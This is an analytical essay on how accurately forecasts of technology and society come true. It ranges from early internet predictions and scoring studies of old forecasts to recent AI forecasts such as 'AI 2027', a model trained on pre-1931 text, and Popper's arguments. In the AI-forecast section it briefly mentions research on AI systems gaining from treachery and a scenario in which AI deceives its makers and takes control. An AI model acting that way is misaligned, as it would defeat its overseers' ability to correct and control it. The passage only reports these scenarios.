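Someone in 1986 could have imagined the reversal. In the nineteenth century, the telegraph made markets work better by cutting the time and cost of communication. It also helped create national markets that suited large firms, which then took over more of their own supply and distribution. Historians knew about both effects. A forecaster could have said that computers would push in both directions and that the outcome would depend on which costs fell faster. That would have been hard to predict, but people could have known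 to measure those costs.

Even a checkable mechanism can be right about its first decade and still be a poor guide to the next. Several studies with good data supported this one before the trend turned.

### Sorting into like-minded groups

Many people in the 1990s expected the internet to create a "global village" in which distance no longer kept people apart. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson agreed that it could, but pointed out that distance also forces people to mix. In a small town, the butcher, the brewer and the baker talk to each other because they are the people available. Online, the baker can talk to other bakers all day and learn more about baking, while losing touch with the people next door.

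Their model has three parts:

- Each person knows something about one or more topics, and learns about others by talking to people.
- Access is the number of people someone could reach. The internet raises it from a few neighbours to almost everyone.
- Capacity is the number of people someone can actually keep up with, which stays small however fast the connection is.

When people have access to fewer others than they have the capacity to talk to, they talk to whoever is nearby. Once they have access to more, they have to choose, and their tastes start to matter.

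To measure the result, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson describe each person's knowledge as a list of numbers, one for each topic. They treat the lists as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. Two people who know the same things in the same proportions score 1, and two people with no topic in common score 0. If there are *T* equally common topics and everyone picks *C* contacts at random, the expected score for two people from different groups is

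(*C*² + 2*C*) / (*C*² + 2*C* + *T*).

With 10 contacts and 20 topics, the score is 120/140, or about 0.86, so people who start with different interests end up knowing much the same things. If everyone uses all 10 contacts for their own topic, the score is 0.

They also define an index of separation between groups, which is 0 when everyone belongs to every group and 1 when no two groups share a member. In one example, there are 12 people with three kinds of interest, and each person can reach all the others but has time for only two contacts.

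| How people use their two contacts | Average similarity of knowledge | Separation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| One reserved for someone of their own kind | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Both reserved for their own kind | 0.25 | 1 |

The average in the bottom row stays above 0 because it includes pairs within the same group, who still know the same things. The middle row matters most because the groups already separate most of the way there, even though nobody dislikes outsiders or refuses to talk to them and people only want one familiar contact out of two.

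More capacity doesn't solve the problem by itself. In another example, each person gets 50% more contacts but uses the extra ones to meet people of the same kind. Everyone learns more about their own subject, but the groups stay as separate as before. Tastes may also narrow over time. Someone who likes wine, for instance, might meet other enthusiasts and end up caring only about fine burgundies.

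Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson predicted all this only conditionally. They claimed that the internet divides people if they want contacts who are more alike than the ones they already have, and mixes them if they want more variety. They wrote that "no single scenario is inevitable". This forecast is less bold than the one about firms and markets, but it gives researchers a specific comparison to make, between people's contacts online and their contacts offline.

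Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2011) made that comparison for American politics in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*. They worked out the conservative share of each news source's audience, then compared the sources the average conservative used with those the average liberal used. The gap was 7.5 percentage points for online news, 1.8 for broadcast television news and 10.4 for national newspapers. It was larger still for the people Americans met in person, including neighbours, colleagues and relatives.

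Neighbours may work in different trades, but they were more alike politically than readers of the same news sites. This counts against the story about the butcher and the baker, which assumes that neighbours are a varied group. Under the model's own condition, moving from the neighbourhood to the web need not separate conservatives from liberals, and could even bring them together. However, the data were collected before most people got news through social media.

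Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) looked for the internet's effect on political polarization and found that polarization had grown fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, such as the elderly. People's own browsing is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, since polarization should then have grown fastest among the heaviest users. The internet could still have affected older people indirectly, for example by changing what politicians say on television.

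An experiment on Facebook came closer to testing the mechanism. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 American users around the 2020 presidential election. Most of what people saw on the site came from sources that shared their politics. For some participants, the researchers cut this content by about a third, so they saw more from the other side and less rudeness. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims.

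People sort themselves, at least on Facebook, but the sorting seems to change their opinions less than many feared. The experiment lasted only a few months, so it can't rule out an effect that builds up over ten years. It also changed what a few thousand people saw but left their friends, their politicians and the rest of the media unchanged. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had suggested that contact between like-minded people "can further polarize their views", and this part of their account has the least support so far.

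Their model may apply better to subjects other than politics, and most of their examples came from those subjects. In economics, the share of articles in leading journals with co-authors in different states or countries rose from 4.6% in the 1960s to 27.6% in the 1990s. Scholars were finding distant colleagues who shared their interests. The tests above provide little evidence about whether those scholars lost touch with colleagues nearby.

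### A confident miss

On 27 February 1995, *Newsweek* published an article by the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll under the headline "The Internet? Bah!" Stoll, who had been online for two decades and had helped catch hackers, wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and "no computer network will change the way government works". He dismissed the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet: "Uh, sure." Poynter (2015) points out that Amazon began selling books online within months.

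Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet includes Stoll's argument against online shopping. He said that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and that the internet lacked a trustworthy way to send money and had no salespeople. The comparison with the mall showed that online trade was small at the time, but not how fast it would grow. Unsafe payment was a real obstacle, but one that engineers could remove. Only the remark about salespeople was a claim about what customers would always need, and many customers turned out not to need them.

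Stoll was wrong about privacy in a similar way. In his book *Silicon Snake Oil*, published the same year, he expected "simple obscurity and the high cost of uncovering information" to go on protecting people from surveillance. He was right that few people will bother to find out about someone if it is expensive, but he assumed it would stay expensive. Anyone who accepted his reasoning but expected searching to become cheap would have predicted the loss of privacy.

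Some of Stoll's article holds up well. In a passage that Gizmodo's *The Internet?* reprints, he thought that letting everybody publish would produce noise and harassment, and that "when most everyone shouts, few listen", which is close to Simon's point about attention. Stoll also doubted that a CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher.

Stoll's article is usually cited as an example of how badly experts predict technology, but it also shows how much other people had predicted. Stoll made fun of "visionaries" who expected people to work from home, shop from online catalogues, buy airline tickets and reserve restaurant tables over the network. These predictions were specific, and everything on the list became ordinary. The visionaries' prediction about politics, that digital networks would make government more democratic, is much harder to call a success.

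### What nobody seems to have specified

People who say that nobody foresaw the internet's effects could point to Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* during the early years of the web. Ten years later, Kelly (2005) wrote that he and others had failed to imagine what the web would become. They had expected something like better television, made by companies for an audience, and had missed "how much of this new world would be manufactured by users".

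downes.ca's *We Are the Web* (2005) disputes this. It replies that many writers did see it coming, and that *Wired* gradually dropped their vision from its pages. Stoll's article supports the reply, since a man who complained in 1995 that every voice could be heard "cheaply and instantly" had clearly noticed that ordinary people would supply the words. He just didn't think anyone would want to read them.

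A better candidate for an unforeseen development is the kind of company that produces almost none of what its users read, ranks that material for billions of people, and makes its money by selling their attention to advertisers. Older forecasts described several parts of this business. Simon had described scarce attention, and Malone and colleagues had described firms that profit by running a marketplace for others. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson mentioned customized news, personalized advertising, and filtering that might take place without people's knowledge or consent. No known forecast from before the mid-1990s combined these parts and predicted that a few such companies would decide what much of the public sees.

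It is hard to be sure that nobody foresaw the internet's effects. Elon University's collection contains more than 4,000 predictions that about a thousand people made between 1990 and 1995, and its compilers say there are many more. They chose not to mark predictions as right or wrong. Still, a co-author of a related survey told Pew Research Center that the team was "struck by the prescience of many experts" in the early days of the web. Asked in that survey in 2004 how the internet had fallen short, some experts said it was much as they had imagined. Others had not expected so much spam or so many viruses, and had hoped that schools, health care and civic life would adopt it faster, according to Pew Research Center's *Looking back, looking forward* (2005). These answers rely on people's memories of what they used to think, and people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than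 they were.

The example gives the unforeseeability defence some support. A forecaster in 1986 deserves no blame for leaving out Facebook, because how the parts would combine depended on inventions and business decisions that nobody had yet made. The defence is weaker for the parts themselves, which people described in advance.

### What the errors made it possible to learn

The scores below use the same four headings as those for Smith, Malthus, Owen and Ricardo, and they are again judgements about a few well-known texts.

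| | Direction | Mechanism | Particulars | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1971 | Right about scarce attention | Right, but hard to get wrong | None about the internet | None |
| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | Supported at first, in doubt since firms began to grow | Incomplete: coordination also became much cheaper inside firms | Good on companies that earn money by running markets | None |
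| Stoll, 1995 | Wrong on shopping and privacy, right about noise | Found real obstacles and assumed they would last | Mostly wrong | Wrong within months about books |
| Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997 | Left open, depending on what people want | Sorting occurs on Facebook, with little sign so far that it changes attitudes | Good on personalized news and advertising | None |

Simon and both MIT groups gave no dates, and it would be unfair to fault them for that, because nobody in 1986 could have known when company-wide software would become cheap. The weak reading of the defence therefore looks right about timing. But all three described a mechanism, and two of them wrote before the web existed.

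If someone in 1986 had predicted only that computers would transform the corporation, the forecast would have looked correct both in 1994, when firms were shrinking, and in 2023, when they had grown. Nobody would have had a reason to ask why the trend had reversed. Malone and colleagues instead predicted that firms would hand work over to markets because coordination was getting cheaper. When large firms grew, economists knew to look at the cost of coordination, and they found that it had been falling inside firms too.

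## When forecasts of technology are scored, which parts come true?

Old forecasts about the internet can support either side of the argument, depending on whether someone quotes Simon or Stoll. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed the debate on long-range forecasting and found that people who think it works list a few forecasts that look prescient in hindsight, while people who think it can't work list a few that failed badly. Some researchers have tried to do better by collecting a whole set of old forecasts and scoring each one against a rule for what counts as correct. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, their results range from 14% to 76% correct. The gap comes partly from what the forecasts were about and partly from the scoring rules.

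### How hindsight misleads

Luck can look like foresight if people forget the failures. Suppose 1,000 people each answer five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. About 31 will get all five right (1,000 / 2⁵). If everyone quotes those 31 and nobody records the other 969, predicting the future looks easy. Spectacular failures can become famous too, as Stoll's did, so the forecasts people remember are a poor sample and can make prediction look either easier or harder than it is.

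Vague wording makes this worse. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) cites a 1980 prediction, from a collection of old forecasts, that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Anyone can check that prediction. But when Kott and Perconti (2018) gathered predictions about future weapons for *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they left out phrases like "growing role of information" because a friendly reader could hardly mark them wrong.

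Looking back also makes it seem obvious which events were important. *Predicting History* describes an attempt to use machine learning to pick out historically important documents from large digital archives. The models found some of them, but they also flagged many documents that turned out not to matter and missed many that did. This partly supports the unforeseeability defence. A reader in 1815 had to pick out an accurate remark from everything else in print, without a later historian's knowledge of what to look for.

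Finally, it matters who does the marking. Forecasts by the futurist Andy Hines and his colleagues scored about 67% for accuracy, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own. On his blog, Hinesight, Hines describes then rereading another study as "cold water". In that study, eight reviewers marked a list by two other futurists and found that fewer than half of the items had come true on time. The lists differed, so generous marking may not explain the whole gap.

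### Inventions

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 technical innovations that were "very likely" by the end of the century. Kahn's biographer called the book "the fundamental text" of the study of the long-term future, according to Coefficient Giving. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct, which is a poor result for innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely.

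About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because there was a trend to follow. By 1967 people could already see that computers were getting steadily cheaper and more powerful, and this continued for the rest of the century.

The economist John Kay had looked back at Kahn and Wiener's work a few years earlier, in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more change than occurred, and would have expected too little only in electronics. This can be reconciled with Albright's results, because if a technology advances faster than a forecaster expected, everything he predicted arrives in time and counts as correct,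 even though he badly underestimated the technology.

Kott and Perconti, at the US Army Research Laboratory, found predictions to be much more accurate. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Four to ten senior Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about information technology again did best, averaging 0.87 for sensors, cyber warfare and command systems. Predictions about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

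The lowest score, 0.50, was for weapons that hit targets in plain sight. This category had only nine predictions, some of which contradicted each other. For example, the novelist expected an aircraft to carry an electromagnetic gun, while another author wrote that no such guns would be available on land or in the air. Two predictions about lasers also conflicted. At most one prediction in each pair could be true, so the low score partly reflects disagreement among the forecasters and does not show that such weapons are unusually hard to predict.

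Kott and Perconti also summarise a study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of forecasts made more than ten years ahead were successful. Fye and colleagues used a stricter rule for dates, requiring the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. An invention predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to appear between 2014 and 2026. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a technology could arrive at any time up to 2020, and a prototype that had passed its tests was enough. The studies used different forecasts, so the rules can't explain the whole difference between 14% and 76%. But it makes sense that people are better at predicting what will exist by a certain date than when it will appear.

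Neither rule penalises a forecaster for what he leaves out. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study, because an army that fails to foresee an important weapon may be in as much trouble as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. Omissions are also the errors most relevant to the defence. Under these rules, Smith, Malthus and Ricardo would have lost no marks for missing sustained economic growth, as long as what they did predict had happened.

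A forecaster can also score well by predicting only easy things. To account for this, Arb Research multiplied 0 to 2 points for correctness by 1 to 5 points for difficulty when it scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Repeating something everyone already knows therefore earns at most 2 points, while a correct prediction with no trend behind it earns 10. Holden Karnofsky, who asked for the study, explains on his blog Cold Takes that he wanted people who had thought hard about the future but had not become famous for getting it right.

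Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. They averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for the combined score, according to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

### From inventions to society

These scores mostly show whether people can predict what engineers will build. Kay noted that shops without staff were technically possible by 1998 but customers didn't want them, so Kahn and Wiener's readers could have been right about the machinery and still wrong about how people would shop. Kott and Perconti deliberately did not ask whether any army had bought a weapon in large numbers, because that depends on politics and wars. They also left out their sources' predictions about how armies would fight, although many of these seemed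 "exceptionally prescient" to them.

One small study tested forecasts about a social institution, mental health care. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence of foresight.

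In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists how likely various countries were to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders and about regions breaking away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts of slow political change in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

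The researchers used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table compares the average scores with those of someone who knew how often such changes would happen overall and gave that same probability every time.

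| | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups did better than the uniform forecast, even though nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the true rate of change. Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring a weapon, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. Specialists had no advantage on borders, where everyone's accuracy fell faster over longer time horizons than it did on nuclear weapons.

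One possible reason is that a country can't build a bomb without years of preparation, much of which outsiders can observe, and specialists know which steps matter. A secession, by contrast, may depend on one close referendum or the outcome of a war. If so, expertise helped where people understood the process and could observe some of its steps. The study didn't test this explanation. It was also small, with 13 participants in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997.

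The questions were also easier than most. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow changes to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe their own design as "loading the methodological dice". The timing made the task easier still, because the forecasters never had to predict the biggest political change of the period, the breakup of the Soviet Union. Tetlock first asked about borders six years after it happened, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan appear only on the 1997 list of possible nuclear powers because neither was an independent country in 1988.

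A defender could reasonably say that the Soviet collapse is the kind of event that matters and the study shows only that people can foresee small changes in quiet times. But the accounts of AI risk that the defence protects describe a gradual decline. If the decline really is gradual, it should be more like the slow changes that these forecasters predicted fairly well than like a sudden collapse.

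### Detailed forecasts of AI

If nobody can describe a transformation in advance, detailed forecasts about AI should go badly wrong. The best-known early one is "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story covering 2022 to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* uses Arb Research's rules to score 35 predictions from the first three years, and rates 19 as right, 9 as partly right or unclear and 7 as wrong. The average correctness score is above 1.3 out of 2, compared with 0.82 for Asimov, who was predicting much further ahead.

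Accuracy fell from seven out of nine predictions for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The marking took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

Many of the successes are about how AI systems would develop. Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" while working on an answer (now called chain of thought), and then to work in groups in which one program calls on another and checks its work (now called agents). In an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. He also felt he had been lucky with the exact years.

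He was wrong about some technical matters too. He expected companies to train agents by having them play games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research. He also thought new factories would end the shortage of computer chips by 2024. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but none could make the most advanced chips.

Kokotajlo's biggest social prediction was that AI would divide the internet. He expected governments, companies and political campaigns to use AI for propaganda and censorship on a huge scale. People who disliked the result would leave for services run by their own side, until liberals and conservatives in the West used completely separate technology. That didn't happen. He thinks he was wrong partly because he assumed technology companies would keep using moderation to favour the left, whereas many stopped and some began to support Donald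 Trump.

This mistake is useful, like the one the MIT researchers made about the size of firms. He had explained why people would separate, so he could look for the step that failed. The amount of propaganda is harder to judge than whether conservatives have their own internet, because only the people who run fake accounts know how many there are and how well they work. He told Collier that there might be as much propaganda as he had predicted, without anyone noticing, or so little that it hardly matters.

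Other social predictions did better. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. He also correctly predicted that researchers would set up situations in which AI systems could gain from treachery, and that people would then argue about what the results meant. He was therefore right about some social developments as well as technical ones, although *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* reports an impression that the technical predictions were generally more accurate.

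Selection bias is also a problem. People scored this essay largely because it seemed to have done well, and nobody has scored most of the other AI forecasts from 2021. "AI 2027" is a better test because it became famous before its predictions came due. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it in April 2025 and promised to check their predictions as they went along. It describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027.

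In early 2026, the AI Futures Project scored the predictions for 2025 in its forecast "AI 2027". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, something the forecast placed a year away would take about 18 months. For example, the best AI system was expected to solve 85% of the problems on a test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, with OpenAI reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

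By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the speed at 70% to 90%. Its biggest numerical error was about public attention. It had expected a particular survey to show growing concern about AI, but the survey showed no increase. The project thinks it may have picked the wrong survey. It also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and make computing power a high priority, but as far as it could tell, the government hadn't done so. It was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones.

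| | AI systems and companies | Society and politics |
|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 looks like" (2021) | Right about chatbots, agents and companies earning back their training costs; wrong about chip factories and training on games | Underestimated how many people would use chatbots; wrong about separate internets; propaganda still unclear |
| "AI 2027" (2025) | Mostly in the predicted direction, at 65% to 90% of the predicted speed | Wrong about China's AI projects and about one survey of public concern |

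The marks for "AI 2027" come from its own authors, and a single percentage makes them look more precise than they are. The result for early 2026 would have been 75% or 84% if the authors had averaged the individual predictions instead of grouping them by subject first. The result can also change quickly. According to a reply to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts, company valuations had been growing at 44% of the predicted speed, but were about on schedule a few months later. Some predictions were also easy, and the authors admit that one long passage was already true when they published it.

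Measuring speed also assumes that events are following the predicted path. If AI progress continued at 75% of the predicted speed, that would be little evidence of whether AI systems would eventually deceive their makers and take control, as they do in one ending of "AI 2027". The parts of the story about losing control are set mostly in 2027 and later, so nobody can score them yet.

Other AI forecasters have had more ordinary results. The annual State of AI Report has scored 69 of its own predictions, mostly for one year ahead, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) scores the main claims of a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the claim that freely available models would fade away.

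Detailed AI forecasts have therefore done much better than we would expect if nobody could describe any part of such a change in advance. But most of their clear successes concern what AI can do and how much money it makes. The defence is mainly about institutions, on which these forecasts contain fewer predictions and more obvious mistakes. They have also been scored over only two or three years, a very short period compared with industrialization. Someone in 1780 could have correctly predicted the next few years of cotton spinning without being able to foresee the factory town.

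### A language model from 1930

A new kind of experiment may avoid some of the problems of hindsight in studying what people once expected of the future. Researchers train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, only on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*, using books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931. Their model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a program adjusts as it learns.

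To test how well talkie anticipates the future, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". A language model works through a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gives the actual next piece a probability of *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A piece with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit of surprise, and a piece with a probability of 1/8 adds 3. The researchers added up the surprise for each description and divided it by the length:

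surprise = −log₂ P(description) / number of bytes.

A byte is roughly one letter, so dividing by bytes stops long descriptions from seeming more surprising just because they are long. Levine and colleagues then averaged the results by decade. Surprise rises after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

Much of the surprise in Talkie's curve may come from names rather than from how unforeseeable the future was. Someone in 1930 could have been certain that people would one day walk on the Moon and still have had no chance of guessing the words "Apollo 11" or "Neil Armstrong". New words and changes in meaning have the same effect. *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) uses statistical methods on a related type of model to separate such effects from the change over time that it studies, whereas Talkie's curve combines them all.

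The low surprise before 1930 doesn't show foresight either, because talkie's training text may have included newspaper reports of those events. Surprise would rise after 1930 even if people at the time had been excellent forecasters, because the training text contained no reports of what came later.

Some texts from after 1930 slipped into talkie's training data, so the model has a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This could be one reason why surprise rises most for the 1950s and 1960s and not immediately after 1930. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the cutoff for the texts. Many are older, so talkie's expectations may be out of date even for 1930.

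Talkie may also miss things that a thoughtful person of the time would have seen. Computers often misread scans of old books, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. When a user asked talkie about a second world war, its answer described one as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026). Many people in 1930 were more worried. Modern AI models also helped train the chat version to hold a conversation, so its answers are not purely those of 1930.

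The main problem is that "On This Day" lists dated events, so the test mostly measures how well talkie predicts particulars and timing. It can't show whether talkie would have predicted that people would leave farming, or that governments would spend a larger share of national income, because such changes don't happen on a single day. A fairer test would compare pairs of sentences that use only words from 1930 and differ only in direction, such as "fewer people will work on farms" and "more people will work on farms". If talkie consistently gave the true sentence a higher probability, that would be evidence that old texts contained clues about the direction of change, even if nobody could have guessed the names and dates. Researchers could test mechanisms in the same way, by giving talkie a cause and comparing the probabilities it assigns to different effects.

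## Is social change unpredictable in principle, and what can still be predicted?

A record of failed forecasts is not enough to show that nobody could have foreseen a change. The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had an argument for unpredictability that relied on logic alone.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist could work out its next stage. His best-known target was Karl Marx, who held that capitalism must give way to socialism. Popper summed up his case in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, and McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, goes through it in five steps:

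1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism is attempting the impossible.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper defended that step by arguing that anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. He also said he had a formal proof that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

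Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, retells the argument as a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and his companion asks what a wheel is. He describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it.

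The story is convincing about the wheel, but the man could have made the vaguer prediction that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads, even with no idea how. Kahn and Wiener did something like this, with some success, when they forecast progress in computing.

Once someone has described the wheel to another person, both can reason about its future effects on trade and war. MacIntyre's argument is therefore an excuse for people who lived before an idea existed, but a much weaker one for those who came after. Ricardo, for example, could read about the power loom by 1821, so he did not have to predict it.

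Popper's step 3 is also stronger than his premises allow. They imply only that people can't predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper accepted this. In a passage from the same preface, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he says that he has refuted predictions of social developments only so far as those developments are "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

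It can be hard to tell which parts those are. McDonough illustrates the argument with Malthus, who could not have known what people would later learn about growing food. Popper's argument excuses the classical economists for not foreseeing artificial fertiliser, which depended on that later knowledge, but not for overlooking coal, which they already burned at home.

MacIntyre thought that inventions were only one reason why social life surprises us. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of the book, lists three more:

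- People can't be sure what they themselves will decide in the future.
- Social life is like a game in which players have imperfect knowledge and take advantage of it, and nobody can be sure who all the players are.
- Pure accidents matter. King William III, for example, died in 1702 after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

Individual decisions and accidents matter less for some forecasts than for others. Owen expected competition to lengthen the working day in cotton mills, and that did not depend on any one mill owner. If one owner had died or had a change of heart, hundreds of others would have faced the same pressure. A structural forecast like this is less vulnerable to such events than a forecast about a particular king, but it is no better protected against inventions or against people who see what is happening and change their strategy.

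MacIntyre also thought that much of life remains predictable. People keep to schedules, large groups show statistical regularities, and nature and social conditions have fairly dependable effects. He compared the best generalizations in social science to proverbs, which are useful even though everyone can think of exceptions.

### Eclipses and revolutions

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy that an eclipse will happen on a particular day because they also know that the conditions for it will hold, since the solar system repeats its movements and empty space isolates it from outside interference. Society is not isolated and does not repeat itself, so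 Popper thought historicists were wrong to treat success in predicting eclipses as a reason to expect success in predicting revolutions.

Popper also thought that a trend could not support a prophecy, because a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He did not deny that trends are useful. Kahn and Wiener's good results on computing probably came from a trend that happened to last. But a forecaster can't tell from falling computer prices alone what would end the trend, while one who knows that prices fall because engineers keep shrinking the components can at least watch for signs that the components are becoming harder to shrink.

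Popper's distinction creates a problem for anyone who uses him to defend a vague forecast of decline. "Institutions will gradually stop serving people" is an unconditional prophecy, and if Popper is right, its lack of conditions is a more serious fault than its lack of detail. A defender who wants Popper's support has to state the conditions under which institutions would stop serving people.

A forecast can also change what happens. McDonough points out that capitalists could learn from Marx's books what might bring them down, which gave them a chance to prevent it. In *Philosophy and Ideology*, Jordan (1963) contrasts such self-defeating prophecies with eclipses, which happen whether or not anyone predicts them. Owen's warning about the mills was also partly self-defeating, but he had said in advance which laws would change the outcome.

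### How to rescue a failed forecast

In his lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Popper says that Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and that events proved them false. He criticises Marx's followers for then reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence to make the two agree again, rather than for the failed predictions.

McDonough's example is Marx's theory that a country has to pass through capitalism before it reaches socialism. The most advanced capitalist country, at the time England, should have got there first, but the revolution came in Russia, which McDonough describes as still feudal. Some Marxists explained that Lenin's genius had allowed the country to skip a stage. But the theory's central claim was that impersonal economic forces, not talented individuals, drive history. If a genius can change the order of the stages, no order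 of events would count against the theory.

Another way to protect the theory was to stop giving dates. The Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin wrote in *Historical Materialism* (1921) that Marxists could not yet predict the speed of social change but could predict its direction. The scores for long-range forecasts suggest he was right that timing is harder to predict. However, a forecaster who gives no deadline needs to include another claim that people can check sooner.

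Marx's theory did include a step, falling pay, that would be visible long before any revolution. In McDonough's summary, capitalists must push workers "harder and harder for less and less pay" until they revolt. But British real wages rose strongly after 1840, so this step looked weak well before 1917, and people could see that without knowing when a revolution would come. Scholars disagree about whether Marx meant that workers would become poorer in absolute terms or only compared with their employers, and the second version is harder to refute.

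Popper compared vague predictions to a fortune-teller's trick of predicting things so loosely that the predictions can hardly fail. But he did not think vague or untestable ideas were worthless. He had no doubt that Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler had seen some things correctly, and he thought their ideas might one day become part of a testable psychology. Until then, he argued, the cases that seemed to confirm their ideas were not evidence. Someone may therefore reasonably keep working on a vague account of the future, but can't count events that fit it as support.

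### Explaining without predicting

A defender could give up on prediction and still want to keep the mechanism. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that evolutionary theory explains the past well without being able to predict the future. Suppose a sudden flood covers a dry region and only the animals that can swim survive. Their ability to swim explains their survival, but nobody could have predicted it because nobody knew that a flood was coming.

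Scriven was right that an explanation can be good even if nobody could have used it to make a forecast. That helps historians, but it is less useful to someone making a claim about the future, since there is no outcome to explain yet. His example also contains a conditional prediction. Before the flood, a biologist could have said that if the region were ever under water, the swimmers would do better than the rest.

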